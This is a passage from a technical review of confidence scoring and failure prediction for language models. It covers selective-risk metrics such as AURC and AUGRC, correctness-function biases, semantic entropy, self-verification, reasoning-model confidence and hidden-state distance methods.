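| AURC | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.300 |
| AUGRC | 0.130 | 0.180 | 0.165 |

The second ranking has the better AURC, although its AUROC is worse than chance. The single error at the top of the first ranking worsens its AURC more than correctly placing two errors at the bottom improves it.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. Its four most confident failures, out of 446, produced the first four peaks in its risk curve. The photographs in the most confident failures were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test data.

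One study tested how often the choice of measure matters by ranking 13 confidence scores on the six datasets of the FD-Shifts image benchmark. When ranks were averaged over 500 random resamples of each test set, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. On the original test sets, the switch changed the top three on only three datasets, but some of the changes were large. On CIFAR-10, for example, one score rose from eighth place to third.

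AUGRC is the better summary for comparing methods across all thresholds, but a particular user may have good reason to prefer the ranking with the better AURC. A shop that releases only its three most confident answers would make one error with the first ranking in the table and none with the second. The shop should measure selective risk at the coverage it plans to use.

### Comparing predictors across models

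Suppose a new version of the model corrects the answers at ranks 9 and 10, while all ten confidence scores stay the same. Only the answer at rank 6 is still wrong.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| AUROC (failures positive) | 0.905 | 0.556 |
| PRR | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| AURC | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| AUGRC | 0.080 | 0.050 |

The new version makes no more errors than the old one at any coverage level, and fewer at 90% and 100%. However, its AUROC is close to chance because the two errors it corrected were the easiest to detect from the confidence score, so only the difficult one remains in the test. PRR falls for the same reason.

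AUROC values from models of different accuracy are not comparable, even when the models answer the same questions, because the predictor has to detect a different set of mistakes for each model. A low AUROC may mean that the predictor is poor, or that the model doesn't make the mistakes that are easy to detect.

AUGRC takes accuracy into account. For a large test set and a model with accuracy a,

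AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed, so a better AUGRC alone doesn't show whether the model or the failure predictor has improved. Excess AURC, an earlier attempt to separate the two effects, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking from the measured AURC. Traub and colleagues cite several papers which found that the result still depends on the model's accuracy.

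The cleanest way to compare confidence scores is to apply them all to one fixed set of answers. This isn't always possible, because some scores require extra training that changes the model's answers. In those cases, a paper should report accuracy alongside any measure of ranking.

### When correctness itself has to be judged

Researchers can check an image classifier's answer by comparing its label with the correct one. A language model can write the same correct answer in many ways, so researchers need a rule, called a correctness function, for deciding whether a generated answer matches the reference answer. Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of correctness function strongly affects an experiment's conclusions.

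ROUGE-L, a common choice for comparing a generated answer with a reference, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Its precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the generated answer, and its recall is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the reference. The F1 version combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

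Suppose the reference answer is "14 days". The reply "You can return your headphones within 14 days of delivery" is correct and contains both words, so its recall is 1. But the reply has ten words, so its precision is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. The wrong reply "30 days" shares one of its two words with the reference and has an F1 of 0.5, so any F1 threshold that accepts the correct reply also accepts the wrong one.

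Researchers have also used very different thresholds, including 0.3 and 0.5 on measures of word overlap. Vashurin and colleagues call the choice quite arbitrary and say it makes AUROC values from different papers incomparable. PRR avoids the threshold by using the quality score directly, but it still depends on how well that score measures quality.

Errors in judging are less harmful if they have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let p be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and q the share marked wrong that really are wrong. A derivation by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, then simplifies to

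measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (p + q − 1)

If p and q are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78 and a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.70. Both values move towards chance, but the better score still has the higher AUROC.

The ranking of failure predictors can change if the confidence score and the errors in judging correctness both depend on the same property of the answer, such as its length. For example, take 50 short and 50 long answers, with 40 right and 10 wrong in each group. A confidence score that depends only on length, and is higher for short answers, has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness function marks half of the long right answers as wrong. It then counts 40 short and 20 long answers as right, and 10 short and 30 long answers as wrong. The measured AUROC rises to 0.71, although the score still contains no information about correctness.

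Real confidence scores can have this bias. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. ROUGE-L F1 also tends to fall with length. A long correct answer can therefore receive both low confidence and a "wrong" mark, which counts as a success for the confidence score.

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight confidence methods and seven correctness functions. They used four datasets of factual questions and four models of about 7 billion parameters: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. The models had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", so correct answers could be much longer than the reference.

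Changing only the correctness function changed how the methods ranked. The clearest sign of bias came from two baselines that used only the answer's length, in tokens or in characters. They were competitive when the correctness function measured word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings (vectors meant to represent meaning), but came last when another language model judged the answers.

Four people judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 to test which correctness functions can be trusted. The functions that agreed best with these judgments were a prompted 72-billion-parameter model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Neither depended noticeably on answer length. The recall version of ROUGE-L came next. It doesn't penalise long answers, but a model can exploit it by listing several candidates along with the correct one.

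These results support using a language model to judge answers to short factual questions, once its judgements have been checked against people's, but they don't rule out other biases. Santilli and colleagues point out that if the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence score, its errors are likely to affect both. A judge's bias towards certain vocabulary or styles might similarly favour methods that ask a model to state its confidence in words.

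### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues built their benchmark to compare nearly 30 confidence methods under the same conditions. Four of its datasets test question answering, covering conversations (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8k). Two more test translation into English, and one tests summarisation. A separate part checks individual claims in generated biographies.

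The main tests used two open models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B. Conversation and trivia answers were scored with AlignScore, and exam and mathematics answers were scored by accuracy. The table gives mean PRR for some of the methods. Each cell lists the question-answering result first, then the result for translation and summarisation.

| Confidence score | Stable LM 2 12B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
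| Probability of the whole answer | 0.43 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.18 |
| CCP: token probabilities, ignoring alternatives that keep the meaning | 0.43 / 0.14 | 0.48 / 0.15 |
| SAR: probabilities weighted by relevance and by similarity among sampled answers | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.48 / 0.26 |
| DegMat: similarity among sampled answers, from text alone | 0.40 / 0.26 | 0.44 / 0.25 |
| Mahalanobis distance from training examples | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
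| P(True): the model's own check of its answer | 0.03 / 0.00 | −0.03 / 0.00 |

The probability of the whole answer, the simplest score in the table, tied or nearly tied for first place on question answering. Santilli and colleagues suspect that length bias inflated its rank in the 2023 paper that introduced the LM-Polygraph software. That explanation is less likely for the newer question-answering results, because AlignScore depended little on length in their tests.

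Whole-answer probability did much worse on long outputs. Its PRR fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210 characters, while DegMat's PRR barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since short and long outputs came largely from different tasks.

Summarisation gives the least reliable results. One method, conditional pointwise mutual information, adjusts token probabilities for how likely the words would be without the source document. With Stable LM, its PRR was 0.61 when ROUGE-L measured summary quality and 0.04 when AlignScore did. Stable LM's summaries averaged only 0.03 on AlignScore, compared with 0.77 for its answers about conversations, so there were few good summaries for any method to identify.

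The benchmark's detailed tables label the ratio "PRR 50%", apparently because the curves stop once the system has rejected half of its outputs. Stopping there would leave out the low coverage levels, where a single confident error affects AURC most.

The ranking of methods also changed with the model and the task. When GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, answered multiple-choice questions, asking it to state its confidence gave a PRR of up to 0.44, while methods based on agreement among its sampled answers reached at most 0.32. On trivia, the agreement methods did better, with 0.60 against 0.55 for stated confidence. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the open models may have been too small for P(True) to work.

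GPT-4 split each biography into claims and judged whether each one was true. Its judgments matched human labels on 98% of a sample of English claims, but on only 89% of those in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. CCP had the highest AUROC for detecting unsupported claims in every language except Chinese, where it tied with P(True). In English biographies by Mistral, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the claim's tokens.

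## Confidence from output probabilities and repeated samples

For an image classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the probability of the predicted class. The classifier makes one choice from a fixed list, so this probability applies to its whole output. A language model makes a similar choice for every token, so a score for the whole answer has to combine the token probabilities.

### From class probability to answer probability

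Write an answer s as the tokens s₁, s₂, …, s_T. Each token's probability depends on the question x and on the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · p(s_T | x, s₁, …, s_T₋₁)

Liu and colleagues present this sequence probability as the counterpart of class probability in text generation. However, a classifier always reports its most likely class, while a language model that picks the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If the most likely continuation of A has probability 0.5 and B has only one continuation, the model writes the answer beginning with A (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), although the answer beginning with B is more likely (0.40).

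Length normalization, which Liu and colleagues credit to Malinin and Gales (2021), offsets the product's bias against long answers by replacing it with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

p(s | x)^(1/T) = exp[(1/T) · Σₜ log p(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)]

Perplexity is 1 divided by this number. The two therefore rank answers identically, with low perplexity corresponding to high confidence.

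Suppose the shop's assistant gives every token of its reply a probability of 0.9, except for the number "14". It might write "14 days" or the ten-word sentence "You can return your headphones within 14 days of delivery". Counting each word as one token gives these scores:

| Reply | Probability of "14" | Whole reply | Length-normalized | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
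| Ten words | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Two words | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Ten words | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 1.24 |

The whole-reply score falls from 0.72 to 0.31 when the assistant adds polite wording, even though the probability of the number stays the same. Normalizing fixes this but can hide a low probability for the number. In the last row, the model gives "14" a probability below 0.5, but eight easily predicted words and "days" raise the average to 0.81, so the reply passes the shop's threshold of 0.80.

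Some methods give more weight to the more important tokens. Liu and colleagues describe taking these weights from the model's attention values or from a second model that estimates each token's importance. Another option is to use the lowest token probability, which is 0.3 in both of the doubtful replies. In a long text, though, the least likely token may just be an unusual choice of word. Perplexity also changes with the subject and style of a text, so a threshold chosen on one kind of text may not suit another.

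### Likely wording and true claims

Even a well-normalized score applies to one string of words. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, "It's Canberra" 0.25, "The capital is Canberra" 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.20. It gives the right city 0.80 in total, but no single wording gets more than 0.30. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as confusing uncertainty about what to answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it, and uses a score based on meaning to avoid the problem.

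Adding up the wordings doesn't help with imitative falsehoods such as the arthritis answer, since the false claim itself can have a high probability.

Token probabilities can also be high when an intermediate claim in an answer conflicts with its conclusion. To address this, *ChainUQ* (2026) computes a confidence score from the model's internal features, then adjusts it using evidence of whether the steps are consistent. This raised AUROC by only 3.1% on average relative to existing methods, but reduced calibration error by up to 45%.

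### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in 2024.

1. **Sample.** The program asks the model the same question several times, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true the other must be too. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes how the program does this one answer at a time. It compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. A small model trained to recognise entailment, such as DeBERTa, or a general model such as GPT-3.5 makes each comparison.
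3. **Compute the entropy.** If group k has a share pₖ of the probability, the semantic entropy is H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

The simplest estimate of pₖ, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, is the number of answers in the group divided by the number of samples. Take ten samples, six meaning Canberra and four meaning Sydney:

H = −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.67 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It ranges from 0, when all ten samples agree in meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by that maximum, which gives 0.29 here.

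Grouping answers by meaning can change the entropy a lot. If the six Canberra answers used three wordings and the four Sydney answers used two, with each wording appearing twice, the entropy over wordings would be ln 5, or 1.61. Ten differently worded answers that all meant Canberra would have the maximum entropy over wordings but a semantic entropy of zero.

Other versions weight each sample by its sequence probability divided by the total for all the samples, a formula given in *Semantic Energy* (2025). If each Canberra answer had a probability of 0.10 and each Sydney answer 0.05, the groups would have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy would fall to 0.56. Weighting uses more information than counting, but it brings back the effect of length, since a long-winded answer gets a small weight.

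Two-way entailment is a strict test. "Canberra, which was founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but the reverse doesn't hold. If one of the six Canberra answers included the date and formed its own group, the entropy would rise from 0.67 to 0.94 without any new disagreement about the capital. The entailment model can also make mistakes, and it varies between implementations. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, notes that its entailment model differs from those in some earlier versions, so results reported as "semantic entropy" don't all come from the same procedure.

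If all ten samples answer "Sydney", there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible uncertainty, even though the answer is wrong. Semantic entropy detects errors that vary from sample to sample, such as an invented date, but not errors that the model repeats. Repeated errors include many of the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA and some of the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

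Taking more samples would help a little if the model sometimes gave the right answer, and not at all if it always answered "Sydney". A model that answers "Canberra" one time in ten has a true entropy of 0.33, but there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten samples will all be "Sydney".

Semantic entropy also measures uncertainty about the question as a whole, not about a particular answer. In the six-to-four case, the shop would get 0.67 whether it was about to send "Canberra" or "Sydney". To get a confidence score for one answer, it can use the share of the ten samples that agree with that answer, which is 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney. Researchers call this self-consistency.

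### How sampling differs from ensembles and dropout

Running a model several times and looking for disagreement is older than language models. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. Test-time dropout, called Monte Carlo dropout in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, approximates an ensemble with a single network. In both methods, the network changes between runs, and each run produces a full set of class probabilities.

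When a program samples ten answers from a language model, the network stays the same and only the choice of tokens is random. Sampling ten labels from a classifier's softmax output would be pointless, because it would give only a rough estimate of probabilities that the program can read directly. With a language model, the program has to sample because the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible wordings, and there are far too many to list.

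The difference affects what disagreement can reveal. With M networks that give probabilities p₁, …, p_M and have the average p̄, a common measure of their disagreement is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σₘ H(pₘ)

Suppose two networks each give Canberra and Sydney probability 0.5. The average distribution and each network's own distribution have entropy 0.69, so I = 0. The networks' predictions agree, and the uncertainty may arise because the question is ambiguous. Now suppose one network gives Canberra probability 1 and the other gives Sydney probability 1. The average is the same, but each network has zero entropy, so I = 0.69. The networks have learned different things, and more training data might resolve the disagreement. Samples from one language model estimate only that model's entropy, so they can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

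An ensemble might therefore catch some of the errors that one model repeats. If ten models trained on different data answered the question about Australia, some might answer "Canberra". But if they were trained on the same web pages, they could all make the same mistake.

These methods are rarely used with large language models because they require so much computation. Liu and colleagues call dropout computationally prohibitive for models with trillions of parameters, and report that ensembles don't reliably give consistent results across different ways of choosing tokens. LoRA ensembles reduce the computation by fine-tuning several small sets of weights added to one shared model. They still require access to the model's weights, whereas sampling requires only its answers.

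### Asking the model to check its answer

In self-verification, a program shows the model the question and its own proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true. This is the P(True) score that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022. The program doesn't need to wait for a written verdict. It reads the logits for the next token and compares "True" with "False":

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_False − ℓ_True))

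If the logit is 4 for "True" and 2 for "False", the score is 0.88. The answer's length and wording affect this score only indirectly, because the program computes it from the verdict's logits instead of the answer's. But the same network produces both the answer and the verdict, so a model that has learned a falsehood may also label it "True".

In the May preprint *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether the second pass helps enough to justify the extra computation. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each option's score was its log-probability, either summed or averaged over its tokens. The highest-scoring option was the answer, and its probability after a softmax over all the options' scores was the confidence. For self-verification, the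 models then judged the answers chosen by the averaged score.

The results for Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, show the difference between the two datasets. AUROC has right answers as the positives:

| | Averaged log-probability | Self-verification | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, AUROC | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge, error at 80% coverage | 0.369 | 0.271 | 0.235 |
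| ARC-Challenge, error at 50% coverage | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.148 |
| TruthfulQA, AUROC | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA, error at 80% coverage | 0.444 | 0.395 | 0.375 |
| TruthfulQA, error at 50% coverage | 0.392 | 0.351 | 0.257 |

On ARC-Challenge, replacing the averaged score with self-verification cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. It also raised the share of questions the system could answer with an error rate of at most 10%, from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, the error rate at 80% coverage fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and the system could answer almost no questions within the 10% limit using either score.

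However, the averaged score is a weak baseline because averaging shrinks the differences between long options. If the summed log-probabilities of two 20-token options differ by 6, softmax gives the more likely option a confidence of 0.998. Averaging reduces the difference to 0.3 and the confidence to 0.57. For two-token options with the same summed difference, the confidence after averaging would be 0.95. The averaged confidence therefore depends partly on option length, which may be one reason its AUROC was close to chance on ARC-Challenge.

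At 80% coverage, the summed score had a lower error rate than self-verification on both datasets, and it needs no second pass. On ARC-Challenge, this was partly because the summed score chose more correct answers. Self-verification was applied to the answers chosen by the averaged score, 39.8% of which were wrong. Even a perfect failure predictor that withheld a fifth of those answers, all of them wrong, would leave an error rate of (0.398 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.248. The summed score's error rate was 0.235, below that limit. Self-verification came close to the limit and had the highest AUROC of the three methods. Applying it to the answers chosen by the summed score might have worked better than either method did, but Phalod did not test that combination.

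Results for the other models were mixed. Phi-2 and the smaller Qwen-1.5B also gained about 0.21 in AUROC over the averaged score on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC was 0.620 with one wording of the verification prompt and 0.548 with another. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, fell to 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so its verification scores tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

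DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a reasoning model, did worse with self-verification on both datasets. But it chose the right option for only 27.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions, little better than guessing among four options. The test scored the options directly, without having the model generate reasoning first, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reasoning model can check its answers in normal use.

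Phalod suggests that a model may notice a fragile chain of reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, and adds that the experiment doesn't demonstrate this. The two datasets differ in other ways, and all the questions were multiple-choice. The explanation fits the ten "Sydney" answers, since a model that always gives that answer has no obvious reason to reject it when it reviews the answer.

### Reasoning models

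Scores based on token probabilities are less informative for reasoning models, because these models write out their working, often thousands of tokens, before the final answer. If the working ends with "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly answer 42, even if it made a mistake in the second line. The probability of the final answer then mostly measures whether the model copied its own conclusion.

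The probability of answer a to question x, whatever the working, is a sum over all possible workings r:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, reaching 42 in six runs and 48 in four. In every run, the probability of the final answer given the question and the reasoning, p(a | x, r), is close to 1, so the model looks certain. But the probability of 42 given only the question, p(42 | x), is about 0.6. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction between uncertainty about a query, which researchers often estimate from several samples, and uncertainty about the final answer given one line of reasoning. Predicting whether a single run will fail requires the uncertainty given that run's reasoning.

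One can also ask the model to state its confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement among samples. They used three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. Each model gave a confidence from 1 to 100 with its answer. When there were several samples, the researchers took the most common answer and averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave it. Their combined score was the unweighted average of stated confidence and agreement.

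Suppose one run answers 42 with 90% confidence and another answers 48 with 80%. If the program breaks the tie in favour of 42, stated confidence is 0.90, agreement is 0.50 and the combined score is their average, 0.70. If both runs had answered 42 with the same confidences, average stated confidence would be 0.85, agreement would be 1 and the combined score would be 0.925.

The table gives AUROC, with right answers as the positives:

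| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence worked better with two samples than either score alone did with eight. This is useful because each additional sample requires generating another full chain of reasoning. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so it leaves most answers tied. Stated confidence breaks those ties, while agreement lowers the score of a confident answer that the second sample contradicts. The weighting of the two scores made little difference.

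The gain in mathematics is probably smaller than it looks. The average gives equal weight to three tasks, one of which has only 60 problems, from the AIME competition. On that task, the combined score with two samples raised AUROC by 0.23, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 on the other two. Taking the most common of several answers can also change which answer the program scores, so the rows don't compare predictors on the same set of answers.

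Agreement between samples beat stated confidence on some tasks. On law questions with two samples, its AUROC was 0.614 against 0.585, and on the AIME problems 0.826 against 0.672. Del and colleagues also tried six ways of obtaining a stated confidence, including a second pass in which the model judged its full working. The simplest, asking for an answer and a number, was among the best in mathematics and science. Using a judge to look for hedging language in the working was the worst everywhere.

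The reliability of stated confidence seems to depend heavily on the kind of model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. In these models, the entropy of the logits in a single pass separated right answers from wrong ones much better. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the reasoning of some rarely included an assessment of confidence until the researchers forced it to.

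The advantage may not last over long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools. Over up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over the whole run also hid overconfidence that appeared only in later steps.

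### When a provider withholds the probabilities

Many companies that sell access to language models return text but few or no probabilities. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covered GPT-5.5 in June 2026, says that developers can see a summary of a model's reasoning but not the raw tokens. Developers therefore can't compute the probability of the full output, even if they can get probabilities for the visible answer.

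Developers often can't get log-probabilities from commercial models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference says that newer reasoning models may not accept the same settings as other models. A thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence score for classification could get log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after requiring the output to follow a fixed format. A November 2025 copy of Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* page lists requests for log-probabilities as ignored and the matching response field as always empty.

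Open models remain an option. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* page describes how to retrieve the log-probability of every generated token from models hosted by DeepInfra, along with up to 20 alternative tokens at each position. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can also read the hidden states.

| Score | What it needs | Usable with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, length-normalized probability, perplexity | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | No |
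| P(True) from logits | Logits or probabilities for "True" and "False" | Only as an estimate, by asking repeatedly |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | Several answers and their probabilities | No |
| Semantic entropy, by counting | Several answers and an entailment model | Yes |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers and a way to match them | Yes |
| Stated confidence | One answer and a number in words or digits | Yes |
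| Dropout or a LoRA ensemble | The model's weights | No |

*ShED-HD* (2025) notes that the counting version of semantic entropy works with models that return only text. P(True) can also be estimated for these models, though less precisely, by asking repeatedly whether an answer is true and taking the fraction of "True" replies. If a model would reply "True" 90% of the time, the fraction from ten replies will typically be off by about 0.1, which may be too imprecise to rank answers whose scores are all close to 0.9.

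Ranking answers by confidence can be nearly as accurate without the model's probabilities. In Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, the text-only method DegMat came close to whole-answer probability on question answering and beat it on translation and summarisation. The main drawback is the extra compute. For the shop's assistant, a second run would roughly double the price of each reply, unless the shop used it only for questions where a wrong answer would be expensive.

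## Distance from reference data in hidden states

Distance methods come from out-of-distribution detection and require access to a model's hidden states. They record the states for a set of reference texts, then measure how far the states for a new question or answer are from the reference states. A large distance is evidence that a text is unusual, but researchers have had to test separately whether it also predicts a wrong answer.

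### Three measures of distance

Straight-line distance treats every direction alike, even if the reference data vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let μ be the average of the reference vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Papers on language models usually give the squared distance of a vector z:

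D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose each vector has two coordinates that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A point 2 units from the average along the first axis is one standard deviation away, so its squared distance is 2²/4 = 1. A point 2 units from the average along the second axis is four standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

The formula also accounts for coordinates that vary together. If both coordinates had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) would have a squared distance of 1.05. The point (1, −1), which breaks the pattern, would have a squared distance of 20.

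If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), ranking inputs by D is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under that Gaussian. The Mahalanobis distance therefore has the same weakness that Li and colleagues found in density scores. In their example, the familiar curve is centred on 0 and the OOD curve on 2. D is 4 for the value −2 and 2.25 for 1.5, so a detector flags −2 before 1.5, even though 1.5 is closer to the centre of the OOD curve.

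The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background set:

R(z) = D(z) − D₀(z)

If the OOD curve is the background, R is 4 − 16 = −12 for the value −2 and 2.25 − 0.25 = 2 for 1.5, so the value closer to the OOD curve correctly gets the higher score. In practice, nobody knows the true distribution of OOD inputs, so researchers use a large sample of web text as the background.

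Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a new vector to the k-th closest reference vector. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data, but the program has to store the reference vectors instead of one average and one matrix, and someone has to choose k.

### From classifiers to summaries and translations

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so researchers usually compute a separate average for each class. A model that writes summaries has no classes. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted the distances to such models. Their models had two parts, an encoder that turns the input into hidden states and a decoder that generates the output from them. They averaged the encoder's final-layer states over all the input tokens to get one input vector, and the decoder's final-layer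 states over all the output tokens to get one output vector. They then fitted four Gaussians:

- one to the input vectors of the training examples;
- one to the vectors of the human-written outputs in the training data;
- one to the input vectors of background texts;
- one to the vectors of the model's own outputs for those background texts.

Ren and colleagues fitted the last Gaussian to the model's own outputs, so nobody had to write summaries of web pages. They also expected these outputs to contain more of the defects that a model produces on unfamiliar material, which would make them differ more from the human-written summaries.

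Their summarization model was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC News articles with short summaries. They fit the Gaussians to 10,000 XSum articles and 10,000 documents from C4, a web crawl. The near-OOD tests were CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, which contain news from other publishers, and the far-OOD tests were Reddit stories and casual dialogues. The table gives AUROC with OOD inputs as the positive class.

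| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | SAMSum dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input Mahalanobis distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output nearest-neighbour distance | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Output Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
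| Output relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression on outputs | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN/DailyMail because the model was usually more confident in its summaries of these articles than in its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this can have low perplexity and still be far from the summaries in the training data.

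The last row shows results for a classifier trained to tell XSum vectors from background vectors. Ren and colleagues show that the relative distance reduces to a classifier of this kind if the two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix. The classifier was the best detector of CNN/DailyMail articles, but it gave near-OOD and far-OOD inputs similar scores. The relative distance gave other publishers' news scores between those of BBC articles and dialogues.

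For translation, they trained an English-French model and fitted the Gaussians to 100,000 sentence pairs from its training data and 100,000 from the web. The input relative distance had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of nine OOD datasets, while perplexity's AUROC never exceeded 0.66.

The exception was legal text, where the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389 and so usually ranked legal sentences as more familiar than in-domain test sentences. Almost half of the distinct words in the legal sample also occurred in a sample of the training data, the highest share of any OOD set. The model translated legal text better than in-domain test sentences, with average scores of 0.78 and 0.67 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1. Failing to flag legal text as OOD would therefore have kept some of the model's best translations.

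### Recognising a dataset or a bad summary

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the distances predict quality. They had three people rate each of 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets, on a scale from 1 to 5, and used the median as the summary's quality rating. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of summary pairs that the distances order correctly by quality minus the share they order wrongly, and runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that 63% of pairs are in the right order.

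| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit stories | SAMSum dialogues | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input relative distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Logistic regression on outputs | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Rank-sum of perplexity and output relative distance | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

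Within XSum, the output relative distance barely correlated with quality. With 100 summaries per dataset, a correlation below about 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

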